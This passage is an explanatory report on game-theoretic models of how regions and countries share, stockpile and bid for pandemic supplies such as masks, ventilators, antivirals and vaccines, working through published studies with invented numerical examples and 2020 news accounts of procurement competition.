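Masks are used up, so a pool of them works differently from a pool of ventilators. The invented wave above adds up to 3,500 patient-days on a ventilator. Chen and colleagues quote a European estimate that an intensive-care patient needs at least 15 sets of protective equipment a day. Each wave therefore uses at least 52,500 sets, and two waves use at least 105,000, however far apart they are. A pool helps only because factories can restock it between the waves.

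den Nijs and colleagues model this refilling, along with its effect on infections. Their two communities have 17 million people each, about as many as the Netherlands, and differ only in the size of their stores and the date of their first case. Each infected person uses four masks a day. Factories can raise output to four times its normal level, but demand grows with the epidemic and can outrun them. Masks pass between the stores under the agreed sharing threshold, and the fuller one store is compared with the other, the faster they flow.

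In den Nijs and colleagues' model, each case causes 2.3 new infections in a community with no masks left. Having any masks in store cuts that by 40%, which gives 2.3 × 0.6, or 1.38, under the formula in their appendix. The published article instead describes the result as fewer than one, which would end the epidemic. At 1.38, masks slow the epidemic without stopping it. Early on, cases double about every 11 days with masks and every three days without.

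The article shows total infections only as colours on charts, but the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic can be used to set limits on them. If each case infects *R* others at the start, the share *z* of people who ever catch the virus solves *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). With *R* at 2.3 about 86% of people catch it, and with *R* at 1.38 about 50% do. The share in a community that runs out of masks partway through falls between these two figures. Sharing can prevent at most about 6 million infections in a community of 17 million, and only if masks would otherwise have run out very early.

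Whether masks run out depends on the size of the stores and the delay between the outbreaks. If two communities can each store 10 million masks, both run out even if they share, because their combined stock is too small. If each can store 70 million, neither runs out, even without sharing. At 30 million each, both run out if they do not share, but neither does if they share and the second outbreak starts 180 days after the first. If the delay is much shorter, the first community avoids a shortage by using its neighbour's masks, but the second runs out because its store has not had time to refill.

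That second community is no worse off than it would have been alone, since it would have run out anyway, but a richer lender can end up worse off. In one set of runs, den Nijs and colleagues paired a community with a small store (10 million items), which was hit first, with one that had a large store (70 million). Each could keep half of its full stock.

| Days between the outbreaks | Small store, hit first | Large store, hit second |
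|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs out | lasts |
| 25 | runs out | runs out |
| 50 | lasts | runs out |
| 75 | lasts | lasts |

Without sharing, the community with the large store would have been protected at any delay. If it lends when the delay is 50 days, it protects its neighbour but loses its own protection. At 25 days, lending leaves both communities unprotected. Den Nijs and colleagues call the fear of lending unjustified because the loss occurs only within a narrow band of short delays and a more generous agreement removes it for some pairs of communities. That conclusion is too hasty, because a region that receives a request does not know how many days it has left. If it might have 25 or 50, refusing is reasonable for a region that considers only its own people.

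The exact number of days means little outside the model, because den Nijs and colleagues chose their values for illustration, and their charts and appendix give normal production levels that differ by a factor of 100. The direction of the result is more robust. Based on it, they recommend that regions sharing equipment also slow the virus's spread between them, for example by restricting travel early, to give the stores time to refill.

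### Transport, nurses and strategy

Both models assume that equipment moves instantly, so a ventilator that one state gives up in the morning can treat a patient in another the same day. If cases double every three days and a ventilator takes three days to pack, ship, check and connect, the receiving region will have twice as many cases when the machine is ready as when it was sent. Officials must then act on a forecast, before the shortage is visible. Adelman's largest plan needed more than 18,000 moves between states, and Adelman wanted the military to run it. *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* makes a small allowance for such delays by assuming that machines from a central store treat slightly fewer patients than machines already on site.

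Neither model includes nurses. Mehrotra and colleagues count a patient as treated once a ventilator is available, which overstates the gain where staff limit treatment more than ventilators do, as they did in Britain before the pandemic. Adelman noted that patients also need intensive-care beds, supplies and workers, according to Healthcare Dive. A pool could include nurses, but they are harder to lend than machines, so a pool would save less than the models suggest.

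The models' most important omission is strategy. Mehrotra and colleagues choose a figure for willingness to share and apply it to every state. The two communities in the mask model agree on a threshold and keep to it. No region hides stock, exaggerates its need or drops out once its own wave is over. The models therefore estimate the benefit of cooperation if it happens.

### The price of anarchy

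Game theorists have a standard measure of what self-interested choice costs. The price of anarchy is the total cost when players choose for themselves, divided by the total cost under a central planner:

price of anarchy = total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest total cost a planner can reach

A price of anarchy of 1 means that the regions' own choices lose nothing compared with the planner's. In the invented game between North and South, both regions keep their machines, and 30 people die in the hit region for lack of them. The planner would lend machines, and 3 people would be expected to die in the spared region as a result. The price of anarchy is 30/3, or 10. If 270 other people die however the ventilators are used, and the total includes them, the ratio falls to 300/273, or about 1.1, although the regions' refusal to lend still leads to 27 more deaths. A price of anarchy close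 to 1 may therefore only mean that the total includes a lot of harm that no choice could have prevented.

*On the efficiency of decentralized epidemic management and application to Covid-19* (Lindamulage De Silva, Lasaulce and Morărescu, 2021) models five regions based on France. Each region chooses how strict to make its social-distancing rules for 30 days. It tries to minimise the sum of an economic loss that grows with strictness and a health loss proportional to the number of its people who become infected. Strict rules in one region also protect its neighbours, so a region that ignores this benefit will tend to choose rules that are too lax.

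They found a price of anarchy of up to 1.2, meaning the regions' total cost was up to a fifth higher than the planner's. They concluded that in such cases a planner should not leave the decision to the regions. They also measured a "price of connectedness", which compares the cost the regions bear with the cost they would expect if no infections reached them from outside. It reached 3, so a region that plans as if its borders were sealed may badly underestimate what the epidemic will cost it.

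The price of anarchy of 1.2 comes from one set of assumptions, in which two of the five regions care only about the economy. The regions choose restrictions, not equipment, and the model has no limit on intensive-care beds, so nobody in it dies because a hospital is full. *A game theory analysis of decentralized epidemic management with opinion dynamics* (Lindamulage De Silva, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to regions that also try to influence public opinion, and again uses the price of anarchy to measure the loss.

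Other assumptions give much larger values. In *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (2025), groups choose their own policies against a virus, and the price of anarchy is e^*R*/*R*, where *R* is again the number of people each case infects at the start. The WHO's early estimates of *R* for COVID-19 ran from 1.4 to 2.4, which give a price of anarchy of 2.9 to 4.6. This game also models behaviour, not equipment, but it implies that selfish choices do more damage when a virus spreads faster.

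A rough equivalent for equipment is the severe shortage in Mehrotra and colleagues' ventilator results when states release none of their own machines, divided by the shortage when they release half. This is only an analogy, since neither figure comes from a game. The ratio is about 62 if states keep 60% of their machines for other patients, but only 1.15 if they keep 75%. Yet sharing prevents more shortage in the second case, 3,702 ventilator-days compared with 1,969. At two weeks per patient, that is a machine for about 264 people compared with about 141.

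## When sharing also protects the lender from infection

Drugs and vaccines that slow an epidemic have the same kind of spillover as masks, so a selfish region may gain by giving them away. The lending condition then needs another term:

α*B* + *G* > *prL*

*G* is the number of lives the gift saves among the giver's own people because fewer infections reach them. Consumable capacity does not come back, so *r* is 1. With the invented values used earlier, *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 30, the right-hand side is 6. A region that cares nothing for its neighbours (α = 0) should still give if the reduction in infections saves more than six of its own people.

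### Drugs for the country where an outbreak starts

In *Selfish Drug Allocation for Containing an International Influenza Pandemic at the Onset*, Sun, Yang and de Véricourt (2009) study the first days of an influenza pandemic. Each country has its own stockpile of antiviral drugs, which can protect healthy people from infection. Each government decides how to use its stockpile, aiming only to protect its own population.

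The virus spreads in steps, following a Reed–Frost model. In each step, every infected person has the same chance *q* of infecting each person who is still susceptible, so someone who meets *I* infected people avoids infection with probability (1 − *q*)^*I*. If *q* is 0.5 and one person in a household of four is infected, each of the other three has an even chance of catching the virus. If two of them do, the last one faces two infected people in the next step and avoids infection with probability 0.25. Sun and colleagues use a version with several countries, where *q* is smaller between countries than within them. They follow only two steps, which keeps the mathematics manageable, and their preliminary numerical work suggests that the lessons hold for the whole epidemic.

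In an invented example of the game, an outbreak begins in a country called Source, which has no drugs. In the first step, 100 infected travellers go from Source to each of two other countries, A and B, which have 100,000 residents each. Each traveller has a one in 50,000 chance of infecting any given resident, so the 100 travellers infect about 200 residents in the second step, or 120 if the country has kept its drugs for its own people. If a country sends its drugs to Source instead, 30 fewer infected travellers reach each of A and B. The table gives the number of residents infected, with A's first.

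| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 80, 80 | 140, 84 |
| A keeps | 84, 140 | 120, 120 |

If B keeps its drugs, A loses by giving. A's gift stops 30 travellers who would have infected 1.2 residents each, which prevents 36 infections. But it leaves A without drugs against the other 70 travellers, who now infect 0.8 more residents each, or 56 in all. If B gives, A's gift still prevents 36 infections, but only 40 travellers still arrive, so A's lack of drugs causes only 32 more. A now gains by giving, because B's gift has made A's drugs less useful at home.

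A game is supermodular if each player gains more from doing more when the others do more. Sun and colleagues prove that their game is supermodular when the chance of infection between countries is small. A supermodular game can have several equilibria, and the example has two, one in which both countries give and one in which both keep. If every country starts by giving all it can and then repeatedly adjusts to what the others are doing, gifts can only shrink, and they settle at the most generous equilibrium. If the countries start by giving nothing and adjust in the same way, gifts can only grow, and they settle at the least generous equilibrium, which can be a different one. All the countries prefer the most generous equilibrium because each gift also protects the others, and Sun and colleagues show that exactly one equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

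Countries may still end up in the worse equilibrium, where neither gives. In the example, A gains 4 by giving if B gives and loses 20 if B does not, so A should give only if it thinks B's chance of giving is above five in six. *Sharing Scarce Flu Vaccine May Be Best*, a press release on Medical Xpress from Duke University, where Sun and Yang worked, acknowledges that it is also an equilibrium for no country to donate.

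In September 2009 President Obama announced that the United States would give away 10% of its swine flu vaccine. The Duke Chronicle (2009) compared this plan to the one in the study. The comparison is loose because the model covers only the onset of an epidemic, and the virus had already reached many countries by then. The researchers left the later stage for further work.

### Plans that help everyone and plans that need a sacrifice

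A central planner would have both countries give. Infections would fall from 120 to 80 in each, and Source would also gain, so the plan is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium in which both keep their drugs. Sun and colleagues identify conditions that guarantee such an improvement. Where they hold, an international body only has to get the countries to agree on a plan that benefits all of them.

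Suppose that B already has 200 cases of its own, who infect its residents at the same rate as the travellers do, and that each gift prevents 500 infections in Source. B then has 1.2 × 300 = 360 new infections if both countries keep their drugs and 2 × 240 = 480 if both give. The planner still wants both to give, because that prevents 1,000 infections in Source and 40 in A, though it causes 120 more in B. B would refuse, because it does better by keeping its drugs whatever A does. A would then refuse too, because it does better by keeping its drugs when B does.

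Sun and colleagues say such cases raise "intriguing ethical issues", because minimising infections worldwide requires some countries to sacrifice part of their own population. Unless others compensate or compel B, it has the same reason to resist as the Buffalo hospitals had.

### Keeping the outbreak from growing

*Decentralized resource allocation to control an epidemic*, by Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, models two selfish countries that each minimise their own infections over the whole epidemic instead of over two steps. It shows that if very few people are infected at the start, the countries always allocate their resources in a way that brings the effective reproduction ratio, the average number of people each case infects under the measures in force, below one, so the outbreak dies out.

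A selfish country will give so much to bring the joint ratio for the two countries below one because the gain is large. Suppose each case in A infects 0.7 people at home, because A has plenty of drugs, while each case in B infects 1.1 people at home. Each case also infects 0.05 people in the other country. The joint ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix made of these four numbers, which is about 1.1, so the epidemic grows. If each country has a million people, about 176,000 people in B catch the virus. They infect 8,800 people in A, who start chains of infection that reach about 29,000 people there before the chains die out. If A sends B enough drugs to make the home figure 0.9 in both countries, the joint ratio falls to 0.95, and a single initial case leads to about 20 cases in the two countries together. A then has fewer drugs to protect its own people, but almost none of them are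 exposed to the virus.

This result is more encouraging than the one about several equilibria, partly because it assumes that the outbreak can still be stopped. Where it can, Wang and colleagues also work out exactly when selfish countries choose the same allocation as a planner. In other cases, selfish countries stop the outbreak but with more total infections than necessary.

### Antivirals in a simulated pandemic

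Bobashev, Cropper and colleagues (2011), in *Policy Response to Pandemic Influenza*, put numbers on the spillovers. They begin with two equal cities, A and B, linked by travel. Without drugs, each case infects 1.5 people at first. Treatment lowers a patient's infectiousness, so the rate of infection falls from β° to

β = β°(1 − *te*)

where *t* is the share of patients treated and *e* is the proportion by which the drug cuts a patient's infectiousness. If a city treats 60% of patients with a drug that cuts infectiousness by 40%, each case infects 1.14 people. The table shows what share of each city's people catch the virus, if it starts in A.

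| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither city treats | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| Only A treats | 30.1% | 56.3% |
| Only B treats | 56.5% | 29.6% |
| Both treat | 24.0% | 23.5% |

Most of the benefit of treatment goes to the city that provides it. A's treatment lowers B's infections by only 1.6 percentage points if B does not treat, and by a further 6.1 points if B does. B's own treatment also works better when A treats, cutting B's infections by 32.8 points instead of 28.3. The two cities' efforts are complements, as in the game that Sun and colleagues analyse.

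Bobashev and colleagues then let each city choose how much to treat. A dose costs 10, and a rich city B values each avoided case at 100. If a poor city A values an avoided case at 5, it treats its patients only because B does. If A values an avoided case at 3, it doesn't treat at all, and B gains by paying for A's drugs. They cost about 1.4 per head of population and bring B a benefit of 6.1 per head. A's people gain even more, as their infections fall from 56.5% to 24%, so both cities are better off. If the virus is somewhat more infectious, with each case infecting 1.75 people at first, B's benefit no longer covers the cost of the drugs.

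The larger model links 288 cities by air travel and starts a pandemic with 100 cases in Jakarta. Rich countries hold enough doses for 10% of their people, and poor countries hold none. In the alternative policy, rich countries give 9.2 million doses, a tenth of their stock, to Indonesia.

| Virus and start date | Rich-country people infected in a year, no gift | With the gift | Rich-country cases prevented per dose given |
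|---|---|---|---|
| Less infectious, January | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.42 |
| Medium, January | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.52 |
| Medium, July | 11.1% | 8.1% | 3.06 |
| Highly infectious, January | 10.3% | 10.8% | −0.51 |

The gift stops the pandemic at its source in the top row but backfires in the bottom row, because it delays the epidemic in northern countries from summer into winter, when influenza spreads more easily. Bobashev and colleagues treat the medium scenario starting in January as standard. In that scenario, rich countries give up about 1.9 doses for each infection they avoid among their own people, which costs at most $58 at $25 to $30 a dose. An American epidemic that infected half the population would cost an estimated $187 per person, or about $374 per infection, so the gift pays for itself even if nobody dies. The half-point gain is uncertain, though. For the July start, the working paper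 gives the rich countries' infection rate without a gift as 11.1% in one place and 10.2% in another, a larger difference than the gain.

Rich countries lose little by giving away these doses, mainly because they would rarely have used them. In the model they treat about a third of infected people, so a stock for 10% of the population lasts until 30% have caught the virus, which rarely happens. Bobashev and colleagues find that a country short of doses prevents more of its own cases by treating its own patients than by donating, unless the donation can contain the pandemic altogether.

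Colizza, Barrat and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling the Worldwide Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, are more optimistic. In their simulation of 3,100 urban areas, a few countries have drugs for 10% of their people, and the two countries hit first, Vietnam and Thailand, receive large stocks in every scenario. When the prepared countries also put a tenth or a fifth of their supplies into a pool for the rest of the world, they have fewer infections themselves. If each case infects 1.7 people, pooling cuts symptomatic cases in the world's regions by a factor of ten to a thousand.

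Much of the lender's protection depends on how fast countries can find and treat patients. Colizza and colleagues assume that poor countries treat as promptly as rich ones. If half of symptomatic patients start treatment each day, pooling contains the pandemic as long as each case infects no more than 1.7 people. If only 30% do, the limit is 1.5. When Bobashev and colleagues modeled weaker health systems in poorer countries, the rich countries needed 4.8 doses, up from 1.9, to avoid one case of their own. Drug use in the borrowing country can also harm the lender. Jnawali, Morsky and Bauch (2017), in *Strategic Interactions in Antiviral Drug Use During an Influenza Pandemic*, point out that using antivirals helps drug-resistant strains evolve, which neither simulation allows for.

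### Paying the source country to vaccinate

A gift of drugs is a single decision taken in an emergency. For vaccines against influenza, which countries buy every year, Mamani (2008), in *Supply Chain Coordination and Influenza Vaccination*, designs a standing contract. The model has one source country, where the epidemic begins, and any number of others. Each government *i* chooses what share of its people to vaccinate so as to minimise

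*b*ᵢ*T*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*D*ᵢ

where *T*ᵢ is the number of its people who catch influenza, *b*ᵢ the cost of each infection, *D*ᵢ the number of doses and *v*ᵢ the cost of each dose. Infections in the source country depend only on its own vaccination, while infections elsewhere depend on vaccination both at home and in the source country.

Mamani proves that when governments choose separately, the source country vaccinates too few people and the others vaccinate too many, compared with what a planner minimising total cost would choose. The source country ignores the infections it exports, and the others buy extra doses to guard against them.

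The contract makes the other countries pay the source country a fixed sum for every dose. Suppose a dose costs $10 and, at the planner's optimum, the last dose in the source country prevents $4 of illness there and $6 abroad. Without the contract, the source country stops vaccinating earlier, when one more dose prevents $10 of illness at home. If the other countries together pay $6 a dose, each dose costs the source country only $4, and it continues to the planner's optimum. The other countries can split the $6 however they like. When some countries lack the money for enough vaccine, the contract adds a transfer to them.

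Vaccination in two countries is not always complementary in this model. Until a country has vaccinated a critical share of its people, enough to stop an outbreak by itself, more vaccination in the source country makes that country's own doses more effective. Above that share, it makes them less effective, and vaccination in the two countries becomes a substitute. Mamani assumes that vaccination is worth more than it costs, so every government with enough money reaches at least the critical share. Helping the source country then lets the others buy less vaccine, whereas in Sun and colleagues' game one country's gift encourages another country to give.

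The published version of *A Game-Theoretic Model of International Influenza Vaccination Coordination* (Mamani, Chick and Simchi-Levi, 2013) estimates that the contract would prevent millions of infections and save tens of millions of dollars, with larger gains when the virus crosses borders more easily. Seasonal influenza costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a magazine from the business school where Chick teaches, so the saving is far below 1% of the total cost. That is a weak incentive for a government to negotiate with a dozen others. Chick thinks a respected third party, such as the WHO, would have to compare the benefits with the cost of running the scheme. The three researchers do not predict whether governments would agree to it.

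Source countries can bargain with their virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending avian influenza samples to the WHO, arguing that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford.

### Vaccines and new variants

A country that hoards vaccine may face another wave of infections years later if the virus keeps spreading elsewhere and evolves to escape immunity. *Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution* (Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) models this with two countries. Country A makes all the vaccine and chooses what fraction to share with Country B, aiming to minimise its own infections from both the original virus and a possible escape variant that spreads 10% more easily. For each week of the epidemic, the model calculates the chance that the variant will emerge and the wave that would follow.

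Sharing usually means more infections in A at first and fewer later, so the choice depends on how much A cares about the future. At a discount rate of 20% a year, an infection five years away counts only about 40% as much as one today, and A keeps all its vaccine. At 1% a year, it shares about 30%. A also shares more if it gives some weight to B's infections, represented by α in the lending condition. A government that expects to face voters within a year or two probably behaves more like a country with the 20% rate.

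How sharing helps A depends on how infectious the virus is. When each case infects two people, sharing 40% of the vaccine lowers the chance that a variant emerges only from 40% to 37%. Sharing still helps because fewer people in B are susceptible when the variant arrives, so B passes fewer infections back to A. When each case infects 1.5 people, equal sharing cuts the chance of a variant from 18% to 2%, because there is enough vaccine to stop the outbreaks in both countries. These benefits come early, so even an impatient country shares.

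In an extended version, B must also decide how much distribution capacity, such as cold storage, to build before it knows how much vaccine A will send. If A sends more than B can distribute, the surplus is wasted, and if B builds more than it needs, it wastes money. In every equilibrium, A therefore sends exactly as much as B can distribute.

How much A can share then depends on the ratio between the cost of distributing a dose and what one infection costs B. If the two costs are equal, A can share as much as it wants. According to Freedman and colleagues, it no longer can once distributing a dose costs more than about 1.25 times as much as an infection. At twice the cost, B builds only a little capacity and A sends less than it would like. At four times, B accepts nothing. For a deadly disease, an infection would cost B so much that the cost of distribution would rarely limit sharing.

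Even when distribution costs little, every level of sharing from zero up to A's preferred amount is an equilibrium. B builds no cold storage if it expects no vaccine, and A sends no vaccine if it sees no cold storage. As in Sun and colleagues' game, both countries prefer the most generous equilibrium but may not reach it.

Country A could overcome the expense of distribution by paying for country B's cold storage, and both might end up better off. In the model A doesn't pay, because both countries decide at the same time and A can't count on B to accept more vaccine, without which the payment brings A no benefit. Freedman and colleagues conclude that international organisations should coordinate vaccine allocation and especially the building of distribution systems. A simpler remedy may be for A to offer in advance to pay for the storage if B agrees to use it, though the model doesn't include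 that option.

Some of this fits the COVID-19 pandemic. After two years, high-income countries had given more than ten times as many vaccinations per person as low-income ones, and some low-income countries wasted doses because they could not afford cold storage in rural areas. The model is less useful for judging how much a real country should have shared. It treats all infections as equally harmful, so it exaggerates what A gains by sharing if vaccinated people who later catch the variant become only mildly ill.

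It also has only one donor. *The rich-to-poor vaccine donation game* (Lampert, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2021) models many vaccine-rich countries, each deciding whether to donate its surplus. Under some conditions in this model, the rich countries as a group do best by donating all or part of their surplus. Such donations are stable only under narrower conditions, because otherwise each country can gain by leaving the donating to the others.

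### Ventilators and beds

A ventilator does not make its patient less infectious, so *e* in Bobashev and colleagues' formula and *G* in the lending condition are both 0, and β stays at β° however many patients get a machine. Most patients who need a ventilator have also been ill for some days and have probably already infected most of the people they were going to infect.

The game between A and B changes when lending has no spillover, as with ventilators. A's loan of ventilators does not reduce the number of infected travellers reaching B, so B's own machines remain just as useful at home and B has no more reason to lend than before. A and B are then back in the prisoner's dilemma between North and South, which has no equilibrium in which both lend.

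Only some loans of beds and staff can protect the lender from infection. Beds in a centre that isolates people with mild illness can do so because they take infectious people out of circulation, and so can staff who test people and trace their contacts. Intensive-care beds, like ventilators, don't bring the lender this benefit. Neither do nurses who treat severely ill patients, and these nurses may carry the virus home. A loan of hospital capacity could even increase the infections that cross the border if it leads the hit region to relax its restrictions sooner.

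A selfish region that has been spared would send masks but keep its ventilators, because the masks alone provide the spillover protection. Sending both together and counting the spillover as a return on the whole package wouldn't change this. In the models, it is also best to give early, at the source, before other places need the supplies. Regions usually ask for ventilators when their hospitals are filling up, by which time the virus has often spread widely and even antivirals would do the lender less good.

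One lesson from the vaccine models applies to ventilators. A borrowed ventilator needs a nurse, just as a donated vaccine needs cold storage, so a lender that doubts the borrower's staffing has the same reason to hold back as Country A. Ventilator loans can also become complements if a third region promises to help the lender during the lender's own wave. The lender then has less to lose by lending its machines, so *L* falls. Each region that joins such an arrangement makes it safer for the others to lend, provided they believe its promise.

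## Stockpiling too little beforehand and bidding too much during the outbreak

A region that trusts its neighbours to help during its own wave can lend more safely, but it also has less reason to buy its own equipment. Much of the equipment bought for a pandemic may never be used, so regions are tempted to let their neighbours pay to buy and store it. Self-interest therefore affects how much capacity exists as well as where it goes. Once an outbreak starts, regions that bought too little order more than they need and outbid one another.

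### Relying on a neighbour's stock

*Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* defines free riding as benefiting from a good or arrangement without contributing as much as its efficient and equitable provision requires. A hypothetical example shows how a sharing agreement can encourage free riding.

Suppose a ventilator costs $20,000 to buy and maintain until it wears out, and a pandemic has a 5% chance of coming in that time. North and South each count a patient who goes without a machine as a loss of $1 million. A machine that a region has a 50% chance of needing in a pandemic is then worth $25,000 to it. In a pandemic, one region has a severe wave and needs 100 machines. The other has a mild wave and needs 40, or escapes and needs none. All four combinations are equally likely.

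Without sharing, each region buys 100 machines, because even the last one is worth $25,000 to it. If the two agree to lend every spare machine free of charge, 50 each is enough to cover a severe wave in one region when the other escapes one. A 51st machine would help North only if North had a severe wave and South a mild one. That happens in one pandemic in four, so the machine is worth only $12,500 to North, and neither North nor South, which faces the same odds, buys it.

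| | Machines bought | Spending | Average number of patients without a machine in a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 200 | $4.0 million | 0 |
| Free sharing, each region choosing its own stock | 100 | $2.0 million | 20 |
| Central planner | 140 | $2.8 million | 0 |

The agreement halves the total stock. Most of the cut is a real saving, since the two regions together never need more than 140 machines. The other 40 machines are cut because of free riding. The planner would buy them, because one region or the other would use them in half of all pandemics. The agreement saves the regions $2 million and adds an expected loss of $1 million, so by their own valuation they are still better off with it, but more patients die than without it.

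Paying for loans can lead the regions to buy the missing machines. Rudi, Kapur and Pyke (2001), in *A two-location inventory model with transshipment and local decision making*, studied two sellers who can send each other surplus stock. If each maximises its own profit, they generally don't stock the amounts that would maximise their joint profit, but the right transfer price corrects this. In the example, a price of $400,000 per borrowed machine is enough. North's 51st machine now also saves it the price of a loan in a quarter of pandemics and earns it that price in another quarter, which raises the machine's value to $22,500. Both regions then buy 70, the planner's total. The price must be high to compensate the owner for the 19 times in 20 when no pandemic comes, but a region that charged $400,000 for a $20,000 machine during a pandemic would face accusations of profiteering.

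### Stockpiling games between hospitals

Adida, DeLaurentis and Lawley (2011), in *Hospital stockpiling for disaster planning*, model this choice for hospitals that have mutual aid agreements. Nobody knows which disaster will come, so each hospital faces a list of scenarios with different numbers of patients. It chooses its stock *s* of one item to minimise its expected cost, which in simplified form is

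*cs* + E[*b* × units borrowed + *k* × units missing]

where *c* is the cost of buying and storing a unit, *b* the cost of borrowing one, *k* the penalty for lacking one, and E the average over the scenarios. Cheap borrowing makes a neighbour's stock a good substitute for the hospital's own, while a high penalty pushes its own stock up. Adida and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium and compare it with the stocks that a central decision maker would choose.

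*Hospital Stockpiling Problems with Inventory Sharing* (Lofgren and Vullikanti, 2016) describes the equilibria of that game as fairly inefficient and extends the game. In the original, a hospital can send its surplus to any other hospital, while in the extension a network sets how much each pair of hospitals can trade and at what price.

A Nash equilibrium is a poor test of such deals, because a loan needs two willing parties. If no hospital has a deal, none can start one alone, so a situation without any loans would pass the test. Lofgren and Vullikanti use pairwise Nash stability instead. A set of stocks and loans is stable in this sense if

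- no hospital can lower its cost by changing only its own stock, with all loans as agreed, and
- no two hospitals can change their stocks and the loans between them so that one gains and the other does not lose.

A hospital with settled loans will add to its stock until its chance of running short falls to *c*/*k*, where *c* is the cost of storing a unit and *k* is the cost of lacking one. If these are $1 and $4, it accepts a shortage in a quarter of scenarios. Some hospitals may hold nothing. In one example with three hospitals in a line, the outer two hold 100 units each, and the middle one holds none and buys 100 from each neighbour when it needs them.

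Lofgren and Vullikanti prove that the set of stocks and loans with the lowest total cost is always stable, so hospitals that negotiate these in pairs, with payment, need not free ride. Other stable outcomes can be much worse. Under the paper's definition of stability, either partner can veto a smaller deal, so a hospital that profits from selling unneeded supplies can keep its neighbours buying them. Lofgren and Vullikanti use such a case to show that, without limits on trade, the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

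Lofgren and Vullikanti then applied the model to the ten largest hospitals in North Carolina, simulating 1,000 epidemics of a flu-like illness. Every hospital could buy from every other at a price that rose with distance, so those in Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill could help one another cheaply. For values of *c*/*k* between 0.5 and 1, they calculated the arrangement with the lowest total cost. Stocks were much smaller than the expected shortages when penalties were low, and much larger when penalties were high.

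These shortages come from the low penalties. They are not evidence of free riding, because the calculation found the cheapest arrangement for all ten hospitals together. At a ratio of 0.5, a hospital on its own would accept a shortage in half of all epidemics, and at 1 it would have no reason to keep any stock. Such ratios are plausible for rare events. If there is a 5% chance of a pandemic before a 50-cent mask expires, a ratio of 0.5 means the hospital counts a missing mask as a $20 loss.

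Stocks can thus be too low because buyers expect to borrow from others or because they care too little about shortages, and a subsidy for buying counteracts both. DeLaurentis arrives at the same remedy in *Hospital stockpiling for influenza pandemics*, using a third game in which a hospital's own stock raises the demand it faces and other hospitals' stocks lower it.

### What carries over to regions

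Regions face the same choice between a certain expense now and a rare shortage later, and they too can count on equipment that others own. Official advice may encourage this. ASPR TRACIE (2016), a US government information service on medical preparedness, advised hospitals to keep three to four days' worth of everyday items and to take into account the stocks of state and local partners. If three hospitals each count on the same cache of 1,000 masks, together they are counting on 2,000 masks that don't exist.

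The hospital games assume that regions lend spare supplies as agreed, but regions often refuse. Regions that expect a refusal therefore stockpile more. In the invented example, they buy 200 machines and never run short. The worst result comes when regions expect help while they are buying but later refuse to lend. Each then has only 50 machines, and in every pandemic 50 patients in the hit region go without. If the loans had arrived, an average of 20 patients would have gone without.

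Patients whose hospital is full can often go to another one in the same city but seldom to another region. More of the harm from a region's shortage therefore falls on its own patients, which gives a region more reason than a hospital to buy supplies beforehand. On the other hand, neighbouring hospitals usually fill up in the same weeks, while regions may peak months apart, so regions gain more from borrowing and from free riding on each other's stockpiles.

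There is little direct evidence that regions free ride. *States are trashing troves of masks and protective gear*, a 2023 Associated Press investigation published by WPR, found that American states were cutting their stocks soon after the pandemic. Wisconsin legislators removed $17.2 million for a warehouse with a 60-day supply, and Pennsylvania was aiming for 15 days, although Missouri had kept 90. Officials attributed the cuts to cost, space and expiry dates, and did not mention borrowing from neighbours. They would have little reason to talk about it publicly, but the simpler explanation is that "memories are short, budgets are tight", as one watchdog put it, and storage is expensive.

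### Ordering more than a region needs

Once an outbreak begins, a region that stockpiled too little has to buy when everyone else does. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 masks, North and South need 80,000 each, and the supplier shares its stock in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50,000. If North doubles its order, it gets about 67,000 and South gets 33,000. If South then doubles its order too, each gets 50,000 again, but the supplier now has orders for 320,000 masks, twice what the regions need.

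*Mechanism design for a fair and equitable approach to global vaccine distribution* (Abedrabboh, Al-Majid and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar temptation for countries that tell a central vaccine supplier how many doses they can use. The supplier can trust a country's report or pay to check it.

American distributors used a cruder defence in 2020. ProPublica's *In desperation New York state pays up to 15 times the normal price* reports that they limited each customer to an allocation based on past purchases, partly to prevent stockpiling. This removes the incentive to inflate orders, but it gives a state no extra supplies when an outbreak hits. New York, with about 40% of the country's cases, had to look for other suppliers.

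Buyers also ordered the same goods from several sellers because any one seller might fail to deliver. This was sensible for each government but collectively wasteful. BuzzFeed News' *After one tweet to President Trump this man got $69 million* reported that New York was cancelling some contracts once it had met most of its needs. Some states bought whatever they could find. WHYY's *Pennsylvania spent $35M on plastic face shields in early 2020* reported that face shields took up nearly a third of the $110 million the state spent on protective equipment and ventilators in the early months.

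Much of this equipment arrived late. WPR reported that at least 15 states later threw some away, including more than 18 million masks and 22 million gowns. Those figures overstate how much of the buying was a mistake, because nobody knew in spring 2020 how long the shortage would last, and some of the discarded stock was a reasonable precaution.

### Bidding for a fixed supply

When sellers go by price, regions compete by raising their bids. Suppose a seller has 1 million masks. North and South each want all of them and value each mask at $6. Each can bid $1 or $3 a mask. The higher bidder takes everything, and equal bidders split the masks. The payoffs, in millions of dollars with North's first, are the value of the masks a region gets minus what it pays:

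| | South bids $1 | South bids $3 |
|---|---|---|
| North bids $1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| North bids $3 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both regions bid $3, and each gets the same 500,000 masks it would have had if both had bid $1. If they could bid any amount, each would have a reason to outbid the other by a cent until the price came close to $6. A single buyer acting for both could pay $1, which is the main argument for joint procurement.

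Governor Cuomo said that buying ventilators was "like being on eBay with 50 other states". FEMA was bidding too. The Associated Press (2020), in *States spent over $7B competing for early virus supplies*, used state purchasing records to compile the fullest account of what states bought that spring. The Los Angeles Times' *California lost in the race for coronavirus face masks* (2020) collected records from 20 states and large cities. Together with ProPublica's figures for New York, they document these prices:

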